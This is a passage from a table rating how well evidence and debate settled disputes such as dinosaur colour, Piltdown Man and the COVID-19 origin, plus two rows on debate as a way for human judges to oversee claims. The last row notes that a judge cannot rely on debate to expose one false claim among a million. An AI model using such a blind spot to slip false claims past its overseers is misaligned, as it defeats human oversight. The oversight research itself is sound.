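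| Dinosaur colour | Melanosomes, which researchers had taken for bacteria | Partial, where chemistry can check shape | Partial, because melanosomes shrink | Poor until methods improved | Some colours are probable, but exact shades remain unknown |
| Younger Dryas impact | Disputed | Weak, with shared authors and methods | Weak, with disputed definitions and missing samples | Good, since critics could test some of the same sites | Most specialists are unconvinced |
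| Piltdown Man | Signs of filing and staining | Poor, since one forger probably supplied both sites | Poor, because most experts saw only casts | Poor until someone suggested forgery | The fraud lasted 41 years |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Disputed | Partial | Partial, because officials concealed some evidence | Good for public evidence and poor for missing records | Both judges chose a natural origin, but the truth is unknown |
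| Debates about hidden stories | Quotations from the story | Not measured | Good, because software checked the wording | Usually good, because both debaters had the story | In the two best results, human judges were right 84% and 88% of the time |
| The large number with hidden factors | One false claim among a million | None, because every claim must hold | Good for any single claim, poor for the whole | None, because neither debater can find the false claim | The judge can't rely on the debate to expose the flaw |
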